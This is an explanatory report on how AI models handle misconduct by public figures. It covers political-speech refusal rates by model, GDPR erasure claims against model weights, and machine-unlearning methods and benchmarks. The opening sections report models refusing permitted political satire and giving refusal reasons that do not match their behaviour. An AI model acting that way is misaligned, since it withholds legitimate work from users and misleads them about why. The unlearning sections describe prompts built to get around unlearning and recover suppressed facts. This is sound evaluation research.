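The omission figures are weaker evidence than the refusals. Most of the models were Western, so the test partly measures disagreement with a Western majority. Some models that omitted more also wrote shorter answers. For people born in China, the models agreed on an accusation or achievement in only 9 of 57 cases. The models date from 2024, and behaviour has since become more varied. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that some Chinese models criticise their government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

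Restrictions can also appear in models from countries without such laws. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions had ten models write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in March 2026. Five of the places punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The queries came from Australia. On average the models refused 34 percent of requests about the first group and 14 percent about the second, but they differed widely:

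| Model | Refusals, places that punish criticism | Refusals, places that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |

These rates do not measure silence about misconduct, because writing a hostile poem is a different task from stating that a court convicted a minister. But two models refused nothing, which shows that such restrictions are avoidable. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the King of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although the request did not come from Thailand. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but still wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles, so a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the actual reason.

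A government or a ruler may send a developer a removal request backed by a law of this kind. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in a provider's own service affects only that service, while one in the model's weights is carried into every copy of the model. A developer that decides it must comply should block the answer only in that country, without changing the weights. The Oversight Board also wants users to see a notice naming the country and the restriction, and wants companies to publish the government requests they receive.

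Developers can borrow a method from Liu and colleagues to check for restrictions they never chose. The researchers gave models political requests that differed only in the country named, and the Chinese models refused more often when the country was China. A developer could ask its assistant about ministers' bribery convictions in twenty countries, matched for seriousness and press coverage, and see which convictions it leaves out.

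## Does the right to erasure apply to AI models?

A person can send an AI developer an erasure request under Article 17 of the GDPR. Google, as a search engine operator, would have to weigh such a request, but an AI developer can reply that its model contains no personal data about the person, so it has nothing to erase. Regulators have disagreed about whether that reply is correct.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

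The right to erasure covers only personal data. Under the GDPR, information counts as personal data if it relates to a person whom someone could identify. Developers found their best support in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who goes by those initials in German. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are usually smaller than words. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
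2. Training records how these pieces relate to each other. That "ller" often follows "Mü" is a pattern in the language and not information about Mia Müller.
3. When the CJEU has found personal data in coded form, as with IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, the code served to point to a particular person or to something of theirs. Tokens, and the numbers that connect them, do not.
4. So the weights hold nothing that "relates" to anyone, and merely storing a model is not processing personal data.

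Researchers have made models reproduce personal details from their training data, which seems to contradict this. The HmbBfDI answered that a correct output may be a coincidence, and that extraction usually takes expert attacks, whose results nobody can verify without the training data. Under CJEU case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI also noted that the Danish regulator had compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions but no personal data.

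The second step is the weak one. The German language explains why "ller" follows "Mü", but not why a model would complete "Edda Morvay was convicted of" with "bribery" rather than "arson". If the model does this reliably, it has learned something about Morvay. Coincidence also cannot easily explain Staufer's finding that models memorise more about people with a larger web presence. Nobody needs an expert attack to learn about a well-known person. The law professor Pesch (2025) points out in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that chatbot users can extract training data with a prompt as simple as "Who is …".

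The European Data Protection Board took a different view in December 2024, after the Irish regulator asked it for a common position. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information can relate to a person even in encoded form, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data is therefore anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

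- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether they meant to or not.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They judge each model separately, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

The EDPB also says that some models can never be anonymous, including any model "designed to reply with personal data from the training" to prompts about a specific person. Users expect an assistant to know who the prime minister is, and its developer would treat a wrong answer as a defect, even while saying that it designed the assistant to be useful in general. Describing a minister's career is therefore intended behavior, whereas revealing a shopkeeper's past is a failure. The claim that a model is anonymous thus seems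 weakest for public figures.

Hamburg's commissioner may have dropped the argument. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the commissioner explicitly gave it up at a May 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Others still hold it. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, by Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), presents responses to a consultation that their employer, the German federal commissioner (BfDI), opened in July 2025. One public body considered a language model an abstract mathematical object and always anonymous. The BfDI (2025) had said when opening the consultation that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim.

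### What each view means for a request

Suppose Morvay asks a developer to erase her 2009 bribery conviction. The two views give her different claims:

| Where the information is | If the Hamburg paper is right | If the model is not anonymous under the EDPB's test |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | She can ask for erasure | She can ask for erasure |
| Weights | She has no claim | She can ask for erasure |
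| Prompts and answers | She can ask for erasure | She can ask for erasure |
| A copy of the weights on another company's server | Storing it creates no duties | That company processes her data too once it uses the model |

The developer can still refuse any of these requests if an exemption applies.

The two views are closer in practice than they look, because Morvay mostly wants the assistant to stop telling people about the verdict, and both let her make a claim about its answers. They differ most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The original developer can filter its own service but not other people's copies, so only a change to the weights before release could affect every copy.

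The EDPB also lists voluntary safeguards that can help a developer justify its training. The developer could let people report facts that a model has memorised, with the prompts that reveal them, and then test unlearning techniques on those facts. It could also accept erasure requests that meet none of the grounds in Article 17. This second safeguard is generous to private people, but the EDPB makes no exception for public figures. Google has turned down most of what politicians asked it to delist, so a developer that applied the safeguard to everyone would give politicians much more than Google does. The developer should limit it to people without a public role.

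There is a good reason to let private people make erasure claims against a model's weights. Pesch warns that a model can undermine the right to be forgotten if it still reveals what a website has deleted or a search engine no longer indexes. A shopkeeper who got a search engine to delist his spent conviction would have gained little if an AI assistant kept repeating it.

### Which articles each side would cite

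A developer needs a legal basis for using personal data in training, and it cannot get consent from everyone whose name appears on the web. It will usually rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6, which requires it to name a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data for this, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. The Cologne court accepted this basis for Meta's training on its users' posts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Pesch calls the judgment an extreme example of how not to weigh interests, because the court did not discuss the model or what Meta would use it for.

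Relying on legitimate interests gives Morvay a way to object. She could use three articles of the GDPR:

- Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. It does not help her against an accurate report of the verdict, though she could argue that the report is incomplete if it omits that the conviction is spent.
- Article 21 lets her object on grounds relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests.
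- Article 17 lets her demand erasure, and a successful objection is one of its grounds.

The most promising route is to object first and then demand erasure, because the developer then has to justify keeping the data. It must normally respond within a month.

The developer's best answer is the exemption in Article 17(3) for processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information. In *GC and Others* the CJEU let a search company rely on its users' freedom of information, and an AI developer could similarly argue that voters need to know about Morvay. Because the exemption covers only what is necessary, it supports answering a voter who asks about her record in office much more strongly than it supports mentioning the verdict to a customer who asks when her garden centre opens.

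A developer might also cite Article 85, which requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression and to provide exemptions for journalism where necessary. These exemptions vary by national law. The CJEU interprets journalism broadly and does not limit it to media companies, but it remarked in *Google Spain* that a search company, unlike a publisher, did not appear to be processing data solely for journalism.

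An even closer precedent is *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017). Two Finnish companies had published tax data on 1.2 million people and offered a service that returned a person's tax details to anyone who texted the name. The Finnish courts did not accept that this was journalism, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the resulting ban. An assistant that returns facts about whatever name a user types resembles the text-message service more than a newsroom, because nobody at the AI developer decided, as a reporter did, that Morvay's trial was worth covering.

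### Why convictions get extra protection

Article 10 of the GDPR sets stricter limits on data about criminal convictions and offences. An organisation may process such data only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards for the people concerned. Only an official authority may keep a comprehensive register of convictions.

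The CJEU takes these limits seriously even when the information was once public. In 2024 it ruled on a case in which the television producer Endemol Shine Finland had orally asked a Finnish court about criminal proceedings against a contestant. It held that the GDPR does not let a court give such information to people who have no specific interest in it.

If Article 10 applied fully to AI training, developers would need a law authorising them to use the vast number of crime reports in web text. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU held that the limits bind search companies only once someone makes a request. It is uncertain whether AI developers get the same treatment. The EDPB mentions Article 10 only briefly in its opinion, the most important European guidance on AI models, and does not analyse how it applies to training.

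Article 10 also fits poorly with the public's interest in officials. It protects data about convictions and, as the CJEU held in *GC and Others*, about criminal investigations, but not a parliamentary ethics committee's finding of misconduct. So a developer could more safely keep the fact that a committee censured Morvay for accepting a holiday than the fact that a court convicted her of taking bribes, even though voters have more reason to know about the bribes.

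### Search engine, publisher or neither?

The outcome of a request depends heavily on what kind of organisation the law takes the developer to be.

| Developer's standing | Limits on conviction data | Journalism exemption | What Morvay could probably get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Apply once she makes a request | No | No mention of the verdict in answers to questions about her by name, unless voters' need to know makes it strictly necessary |
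| Publisher | National law on journalism can lift them | Yes | Very little, or at most the removal of her name if she shows serious harm |
| Neither | Apply from the start of training | No | Erasure from the weights unless the Article 17 exemption applies, and perhaps a finding that the training was unlawful |

Retrieval fits the search engine model well, because an assistant that fetches the newspaper's report and links to it does much the same thing as a search engine. The developer can leave the page out of answers about Morvay while the newspaper keeps it online.

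Answers that a model generates from its weights are harder to classify. The CJEU was lenient towards search companies because they are responsible for listing a page under a person's name, not for the page's content. An AI developer copies the page into its training data, and its model then produces a statement about Morvay in new words, often without a link. That resembles publishing, but no editor chose or checked the statement. Few developers would want to claim a publisher's standing, because they would then be responsible, as a publisher is, for what the assistant writes.

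On a strict reading, then, a developer is neither a search engine nor a publisher when its model answers from the weights. Hardly anyone would defend the result, because a developer could not lawfully train a model on news reports that a court had convicted a head of government. It seems most sensible for courts to apply the limits to weights only after a request, as they do for search results. They would then ask whether voters' freedom of information makes it strictly necessary for the assistant to keep naming the person. Morvay's request would probably fail while she was running for mayor, but it might succeed after her fifteen years at the garden centre.

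### What regulators have enforced

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator to act when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. Before letting the service return, it required OpenAI to give people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, ways to object to the processing of their data and to have false information about them corrected or erased. OpenAI told the regulator that it could not yet correct inaccurate statements, a right under Article 16 of the GDPR, and instead let people request erasure, a right under Article 17.

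In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the grounds were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also faulted the company for not notifying it of a data breach. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

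ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone, without considering whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its European headquarters in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, and OpenAI had established itself in Ireland while the Italian investigation was under way. Italian law lets the Garante challenge such a judgment only before the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law, so even a successful challenge might not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis.

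Someone like Morvay can still complain about OpenAI to her own country's regulator, but the Irish regulator would lead the case. Her regulator may know local politics well enough to judge whether an old scandal still matters, while Ireland's would have to learn this from others.

Europe's regulators also spent 2025 examining how organisations of all kinds handle erasure requests. They chose the subject because people often use this right and complain about it, according to Matheson's *EDPB Publishes CEF Report on the Right to Erasure* (2026). Thirty-two authorities took part, and nine opened or continued formal investigations. The law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* (2026) says that 764 controllers responded and that many fell short. The exercise did not focus on AI developers, so it does not show how they handle requests. But if many organisations struggle to delete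 records from ordinary databases, there is little reason to expect AI developers to do better at deleting data from model weights.

### The EU's proposed changes

The EU may soon change the rules for AI training. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. As the law firm Noerr (2026) describes it, the package would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that, roughly, information counted as personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. Another provision, Article 88c, would have confirmed that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI.

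Narrowing the definition of personal data would have done little for a developer facing Morvay, because the answer identifies her by name. It would have mattered more to people whose data carry a code instead of a name. The EDPB and the EDPS, the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, strongly urged lawmakers not to adopt the change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the trade site PPC Land, they also thought Article 88c was unnecessary because the EDPB's opinion already allowed developers to rely on legitimate interests.

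The EU's governments changed their minds about Article 88c within months. In April 2026 a draft by the Council, which represents them, rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October the Council adopted a position that includes a version of it, now called Article 88 bis, but leaves the wording of the definition alone. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises the parts that bear on erasure:

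- Developers could rely on legitimate interests, but would still have to weigh them against people's rights.
- People could object under Article 21 whatever the developer's legal basis.
- If a developer finds sensitive data such as health information in its training data, it must delete them. If it cannot, it must keep them out of the model's outputs.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb takes a much less favourable view of the same text. It argues that companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights, and that the right to object would apply even without the new reference to it. If noyb is right about the first point, objections would become harder to win, and most erasure requests against models depend on objections.

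The proposed rule on sensitive data would accept an output filter where deletion is not possible. But it covers only the categories in Article 9, such as health and political opinions, and convictions come under Article 10. Unless lawmakers extend the rule, a developer would have clearer permission to hold a stray fact about Morvay's health than about her bribery verdict. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.

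### One set of weights for every country

The Court of Justice of the EU set the territorial limits of the right to be forgotten in *Google v CNIL* (2019). France's regulator, the CNIL, had ordered Google to apply delistings to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google refused and offered instead to block the links for users in the requester's country, and the CNIL fined it €100,000. The court held that EU law does not currently require worldwide delisting. A search company must delist on its versions for all EU countries and, where necessary, take measures that prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from finding the links through other versions. The court noted that many countries outside the EU have no such right or balance privacy against access to information differently.

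The EU Court of Justice did not forbid worldwide delisting, so a national regulator or court may still order it after weighing the person's privacy against freedom of information. France's Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's fine against Google in 2020.

This compromise works because a search engine can show different results in different countries. A developer can do the same with an assistant's answers by applying an output filter only to users in the EU. Changes to the weights can't be limited in this way, because the same weights produce the answers in every country. If a developer removed Morvay's conviction from the weights to satisfy a European regulator, it would also remove it for users in Argentina, Brazil and the United States, where the highest courts have rejected or sharply limited such claims. Training a separate European model for each request would be far too expensive.

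A European regulator could reply that the limit in *Google v CNIL* applies to access, not storage. When a newspaper erases an article, it disappears for readers everywhere, and nobody thinks this exceeds EU law. If the weights hold Morvay's data, erasing that data would also affect everyone. This is a serious argument when the data concerns a private person, but applying it to a politician would let one country's view of her determine what users worldwide can learn about her. The CJEU observed that the public interest in a piece of information can vary even between EU countries.

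For public figures, regional filters on answers fit the judgment better than changes to the weights. They leave the verdict available in countries that refuse such claims, and a developer can lift them if Morvay returns to politics. Open-weight models are again the exception, because the original developer cannot control where or how other people run them.

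## Can a trained model be made to forget one fact about one person?

If a court ordered an AI developer to erase Edda Morvay's bribery conviction from a model's weights, the developer would have to find out whether the weights contain it, change them, and then show that the change worked. Researchers have made progress on all three steps since 2024. They can often make a model stop stating a fact, but they cannot yet show that the fact is gone from the weights. Removing a single fact also seems harder than removing everything about a person.

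### How a fact gets into the weights

During training, software feeds the model text and compares the model's prediction for each next word with the word that follows. The error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent.

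One report of Morvay's trial changes the weights very little. If forty reports give the verdict in different words, they push the weights in a similar direction, and the model may complete "Edda Morvay took" with "bribes" in a sentence that was not in its training data. Staufer distinguishes word-for-word memorisation from this looser kind, in which a model restates the content of its training text in other words. Removing duplicate pages from the training data greatly reduces memorisation, but it would leave in forty reports that are worded differently.

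Earlier research traced factual recall partly to particular components inside a model's layers. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* that the internal signals that tell one person from another were strongest in the middle and later layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. So the conviction probably isn't spread evenly through the weights. But the weights that carry it also carry other facts, which makes it difficult to remove.

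### Testing whether a model links a name to a fact

Staufer's test ranks the true fact about a person against false ones. His dataset, WikiMem, has more than 5,000 sentence templates for 243 properties of people, such as occupation, spouse and "convicted of". To test Morvay's conviction, a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Write the sentence "Edda Morvay was convicted of bribery" in eleven wordings.
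2. Make copies that replace "bribery" with up to 100 other offences.
3. Measure how improbable the model finds each sentence.
4. Correct for what the model would guess about anybody, and about anybody with a similar name.
5. Count the fact as memorised if "bribery" comes first.

The fourth step matters because a model may find bribery a likely offence for anyone. The score for a name and a value is

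score = [N(anyone) − N(name)] − average of [N(anyone) − N(similar name)]

N is the negative log-likelihood of the sentence, which is higher when the model gives the sentence a lower probability. "Anyone" stands for a generic subject such as "This person", and the similar names are scrambled versions of the real one. The first bracket measures how much Morvay's name raises the probability of "bribery". The second subtracts the increase that a similar-looking name would produce.

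Staufer ran the test on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. On Llama 3.1 8B, the true value came first in every wording for 38.8 percent of the facts about well-known people and 22.4 percent of those about lesser-known people. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80 percent. This looser standard seems right for an erasure request, because one successful question is enough to reveal the fact. Larger models did not always hold more facts, but they gave the true value a bigger lead.

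The study covered only occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. The dataset also includes "convicted of", but the study did not test it, so the results do not show how often models have learned people's criminal convictions. The prompts were all in English, and some false values may have scored lower only because they made an awkward sentence. The test also works only for facts that someone thinks to check, so it can't list everything a model has learned about Morvay.

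### Ten facts, one to remove

Suppose the test shows that a model has learned these ten facts:

1. Morvay comes from a port town.
2. She trained as a civil engineer.
3. She was deputy minister for ports from 2004 to 2008.
4. She signed the dredging contract in 2006.
5. In 2009 a court convicted her of taking bribes over that contract.
6. The same court convicted Anton Reske, the dredging company's director, of paying them.
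7. Two firms that had bid honestly later won compensation.
8. Ilse Tarn succeeded her as deputy minister.
9. The ministry rewrote its tender rules in 2010 because of the affair.
10. She has run a garden centre since 2011.

The forget set, the data whose effect the developer wants to remove, consists of questions and answers that state fact 5, in many wordings and ideally in several languages. The retain set, which protects what the model should keep, covers the other nine facts and a sample of unrelated text. The developer would then check the changed model with questions like these:

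| Question | Before | After, if the change succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| What did a court convict Morvay of? | Bribery | The model has no information about a conviction |
| Who was deputy minister for ports in 2006? | Morvay | Morvay |
| Who paid bribes over the dredging contract? | Reske | Reske |
| Why did the ministry change its tender rules? | The bribery affair | The bribery affair |
| Who took Reske's bribes? | Morvay | Unclear |

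If the model still knows that Reske bribed the official responsible for the contract, and that Morvay signed it, it can infer that Morvay took the bribe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes this problem with the example of a company's chief executive. A model that has forgotten who holds the post can infer it from statements that the same person oversees operations and signs executive decisions. This leaves the developer with two poor options, which are to accept that the model can still infer the conviction or to remove parts of facts 4, 6, 7 and 9 as well.

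### Methods for changing the weights

The most reliable method is to delete every document that reports the conviction and retrain the model from scratch. This meets the strict definition of unlearning, so researchers judge other methods by how close they come to a retrained model. But retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars and take weeks, according to *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025). An older shortcut divides the training data into parts so that a developer only has to retrain on the affected part, but this is also too expensive for large language models.

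Even perfect retraining can leave a model that gives false answers. Savelli and colleagues asked a model for a fictional actor's birth date that it had never seen, and it made one up. Asked about Morvay's conviction, a retrained model could similarly name fraud or assault, which would be worse for her than the truth. The developer would have to train it separately to say that it doesn't know.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. The developer shows the model the forget set and adjusts the weights to make the true answers less probable, by minimising

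L(GA) = average over the forget set of log p(answer | question)

This quantity has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the updates can keep the same strength even after the model has stopped giving the answer. In their experiments the model's general ability soon dropped to zero, and it produced gibberish. The usual remedy is to add a second term that protects the retain set:

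L = L(GA) + λ × L(retain)

L(retain) is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's. λ sets how strongly training preserves the model's behavior on the retain set.

**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) slows the push down as the answer disappears. It adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, here the answers to be forgotten. Its loss is

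L(NPO) = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + rᵝ)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Working out its gradient shows that each update equals the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods agree. Suppose β is 1 and the probability of "bribery" has fallen from 0.6 to 0.006. Then r is 0.01 and the multiplier is about 0.02, so NPO pushes only a fiftieth as hard. With a β close to zero, it becomes gradient ascent again.

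Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO still needs a retain term, and the weight of that term is hard to set. Xu, Du and colleagues' survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing the weight improved both forgetting and general ability at first, but increasing it further made forgetting worse.

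**Changing internal representations** alters the activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer computes while the model reads a prompt. One well-known method, representation misdirection, trains the weights so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while activations for the retain set stay as they were. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) instead moves a person's activations towards those the model produces for names it doesn't know, which seems closer to what a requester wants. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, class methods that redirect activations as suppression, because the model may still encode information it no longer gives. They add that many methods meant to remove knowledge, including gradient ascent, may also only suppress it.

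**Fact editing** finds the weights that link a subject to a value and overwrites the link, so it needs a new value to replace the old one. If the developer replaces "bribery" with "nothing", voters who use the model will read that Morvay has a clean record, which is false. The edit may also leave traces of the old value, so in their survey Xu and colleagues accept editing as evidence of removal only as far as someone has tested for those traces.

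### Removing a fact and removing a person

Much of the research aims to remove a whole person from a model. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this goal with the actor Jackie Chan. The model should lose every fact about him, from his birthplace to his role in *Rush Hour*, however a user phrases the question. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) defines the target more widely, as every fact in which the person is the subject or the object. Forgetting Morvay would therefore also remove "Reske bribed Morvay", although that is also a fact about Reske.

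Making a model forget a person entirely may be just what someone private wants if their name appears on only three web pages, but for Morvay, a former deputy minister, it would remove her years in office and the contract she signed along with the conviction. A test prompt in *Cortex* (2026) instructs a model to claim that it has never heard of ten famous people, including Confucius, Warren Buffett and Prince Harry, and to leave them out of answers to broader questions. A model that treated Morvay this way would give an incomplete account of her government, even to people who hadn't asked about her.

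Savelli and colleagues compared removing whole people from a model with removing selected facts about them. They invented 1,000 actors and directors, with 20 facts each, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and trained two small Llama models on the biographies. After trying each kind of removal, they scored how closely the wording of each answer matched the correct one, from 0 to 100. A retrained model still scores about 30, because a wrong answer often shares most of its words with the right one.

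On the smaller model, every method came closer to the retrained model's score when removing whole people than when removing single facts. Gradient ascent badly damaged the model when used to remove single facts. One method that stayed close to the original model's predictions lowered the score for whole people from 79.5 to 38.1, but the score for single facts only to 64.6. On the larger model, the best result was 32.4 for whole people, down from 49.2, and 39.2 for single facts, down from 47.6.

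The larger model's advantage on whole people came from one method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". For single facts, that method's published scores are identical in nearly every column to those for training a little more on the retain set, which may be a copying error. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best. Still, it makes sense that removing one fact is difficult, because the facts that must stay share the same name.

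### From invented authors to real people

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was the standard early benchmark. Its creators used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. The task was to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and retain the rest. Because the authors are invented, a model trained only on the retained ones is a fair standard for comparison. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the altered model with that standard, so a high value means the test found no clear difference. "Model utility" measures how well the altered model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

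None of the four methods tested in "TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" worked well. By 2026, Mahmood and colleagues had reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the task of forgetting 20 authors, while matching the utility of a model that had never seen those authors. This is real progress, but the benchmark makes the problem easy because the facts come from one known source and the model learns them just before forgetting them.

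Maini and colleagues chose fictitious authors partly because they expected people to claim the right to be forgotten only over documents that are rare in the training data. They asked what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president, and thought removing data about public figures was much less important. A deputy minister falls between these cases because she is much better documented than someone with a single Wikipedia article, but has far more reason than a pop star to want something removed.

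RWKU, another 2024 benchmark, tests unlearning on real famous people, whom models learned about from many sources. It checks for remaining knowledge with questions, fill-in-the-blank prompts and prompts designed to get around the unlearning. According to Staufer, it covers only a narrow range of easily checked facts, such as occupation and date of birth.

Mahmood and colleagues used similar prompts in their 2026 study of real people. Their method, ERUF, finds the pattern of activations that marks a person, weakens it, and trains the model to behave permanently as if the pattern were weakened. They compared ERUF with four other methods for removing everything about a person from Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how often answers named the person, how much probability the model gave to words associated with the person, including words it did not write, and how often indirect questions recovered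 information.

| Method | Answers naming the person | Hidden signal (original model = 1) | Recovery through indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not reported | 1 | 63.9% |
| ERUF | 1.1% | 0.05 | 20.2% |
| OPT-OUT | 50.0% | 1.62 | 54.4% |
| ReGLU | 1.5% | 13.13 | 72.1% |
| LUNAR | 56.1% | 7.57 | 70.2% |
| SimNPO | 72.7% | 0.82 | 74.6% |

After ReGLU, the hidden signal was thirteen times as strong as before, and indirect questions worked better than they had on the original model. A developer who checked only whether the model still named the person would have missed this and thought the method a success. The comparison favours ERUF somewhat, because its inventors ran the tests and nobody had tuned the other methods to resist such questions. Even with ERUF, one in five attempts succeeded. It also did worse on some other models, such as DeepSeek's 3B model, which still named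 the person in 46 percent of answers. Mahmood and colleagues say that their results do not guarantee permanent deletion.

Indirect questions in other languages were among the hardest for ERUF to resist. Savelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which unlearning in one language did not reliably carry over to others. A developer that used only English examples to remove Morvay's conviction might therefore leave it available to people who ask in the language of the newspaper that reported it, probably including her voters. Savelli and colleagues' tables combine the five languages, so they do not show in which languages unlearning worked less well.

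### Hundreds of requests in a row

A real developer would receive requests continually. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, applied up to 300 removals in a row to models of up to 14 billion weights. They scored both forgetting and retained knowledge by closeness to a reference model that had never seen the removed material, so 1 is a perfect match and removing too much costs as much as removing too little. For Llama-3-8B the results were:

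| Method | Forgetting after 60 / 300 requests | Retained knowledge after 60 / 300 | School maths problems solved after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.09 | 50.8% |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 57.0% |

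FIT, the new method, skips text that repeats earlier requests, chooses a gentler or harsher technique for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers most relevant to that request. It kept the model's general abilities almost intact, but after 300 requests the model's match with the reference model had fallen by about a quarter. Rzeczpospolita counted 246,600 requests to Google between January and mid-October 2026, or about 860 a day. At that rate, 300 would arrive in roughly eight hours. An AI developer might get fewer requests and could process them in batches, but it would also have to keep the earlier removals working.

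The study attributes part of the decline to overlap between requests. When several requests contain similar text, each removal makes the model less likely to produce the same words, until it loses words it needs elsewhere. Officials' requests may be especially prone to this problem, because reports of their convictions share so much vocabulary. After a hundred requests from people convicted of bribery, a model might become worse at discussing bribery trials in general. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the invented texts in the study were not about court cases.

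### Weak tests and returning facts

Tests of unlearning can make a method look more or less successful than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that the same method could appear to succeed or fail depending on whether the test used multiple-choice or open questions. Some tests that try to recover lost facts also supply information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model still held the fact. The researchers also found a flaw in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Training a model on questions about some of these authors improved its answers about other, unrelated ones.

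A model's answers can also reveal that someone has altered it. Savelli and colleagues point out that the model they trained to say "I don't know" did so in a distinctive way for exactly the people it had to forget. They also ran a test for whether particular data were in the training set, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. For whole people, the original larger model scored 0.90, the retrained one scored 0.51, and none of the unlearned ones scored below 0.85, so by this measure unlearning removed little of the trace.

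Facts can also come back. Several research groups have found that a modest amount of further training, sometimes on unrelated material, restores much of what an unlearning method appeared to remove. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can have a similar effect. Developers routinely train and compress their models after release, so this can happen by accident. A test result for Morvay's conviction therefore applies only to the version of the model that the developer tested.

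### Damage to linked facts

Some methods protect other knowledge much better than others. In the comparison by Mahmood and colleagues, ReGLU made the model 51 percent worse at predicting ordinary text and LUNAR made it 33 percent worse, while ERUF changed its performance by less than one percent. But a general score like this can hide damage to knowledge closely related to the target, such as a wrong answer about Morvay's successor.

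*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives examples of local damage that appears when a user supplies facts about a person the model was supposed to forget. Asked about an invented author from Karachi, a model altered with NPO answered that she grew up in Tokyo, and one altered with representation misdirection produced a string of meaningless syllables. Models that the study trained to keep using information in the prompt after unlearning gave sensible answers. This matters for misconduct because a reporter might paste the old article about Morvay into an assistant and ask for a summary. An assistant that garbled it would be interfering with the reporter's use of a document they already had.

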